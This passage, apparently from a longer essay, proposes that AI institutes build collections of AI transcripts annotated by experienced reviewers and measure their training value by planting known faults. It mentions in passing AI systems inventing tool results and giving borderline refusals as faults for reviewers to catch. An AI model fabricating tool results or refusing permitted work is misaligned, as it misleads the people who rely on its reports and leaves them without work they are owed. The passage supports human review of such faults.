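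AI institutes could build a similar collection of transcripts, with experienced readers' notes on faults, invented tool results and borderline refusals. Such examples can teach distinctions that a written rule misses, and unlike a correctly greased thread, they can be copied exactly. They would help less with faults nobody has seen before, and a new reader might still need to work through those with an experienced one, in person or on a call. An institute could measure the benefit by planting known faults in a set of transcripts and comparing how many faults new readers find with the examples and with only a written guide.
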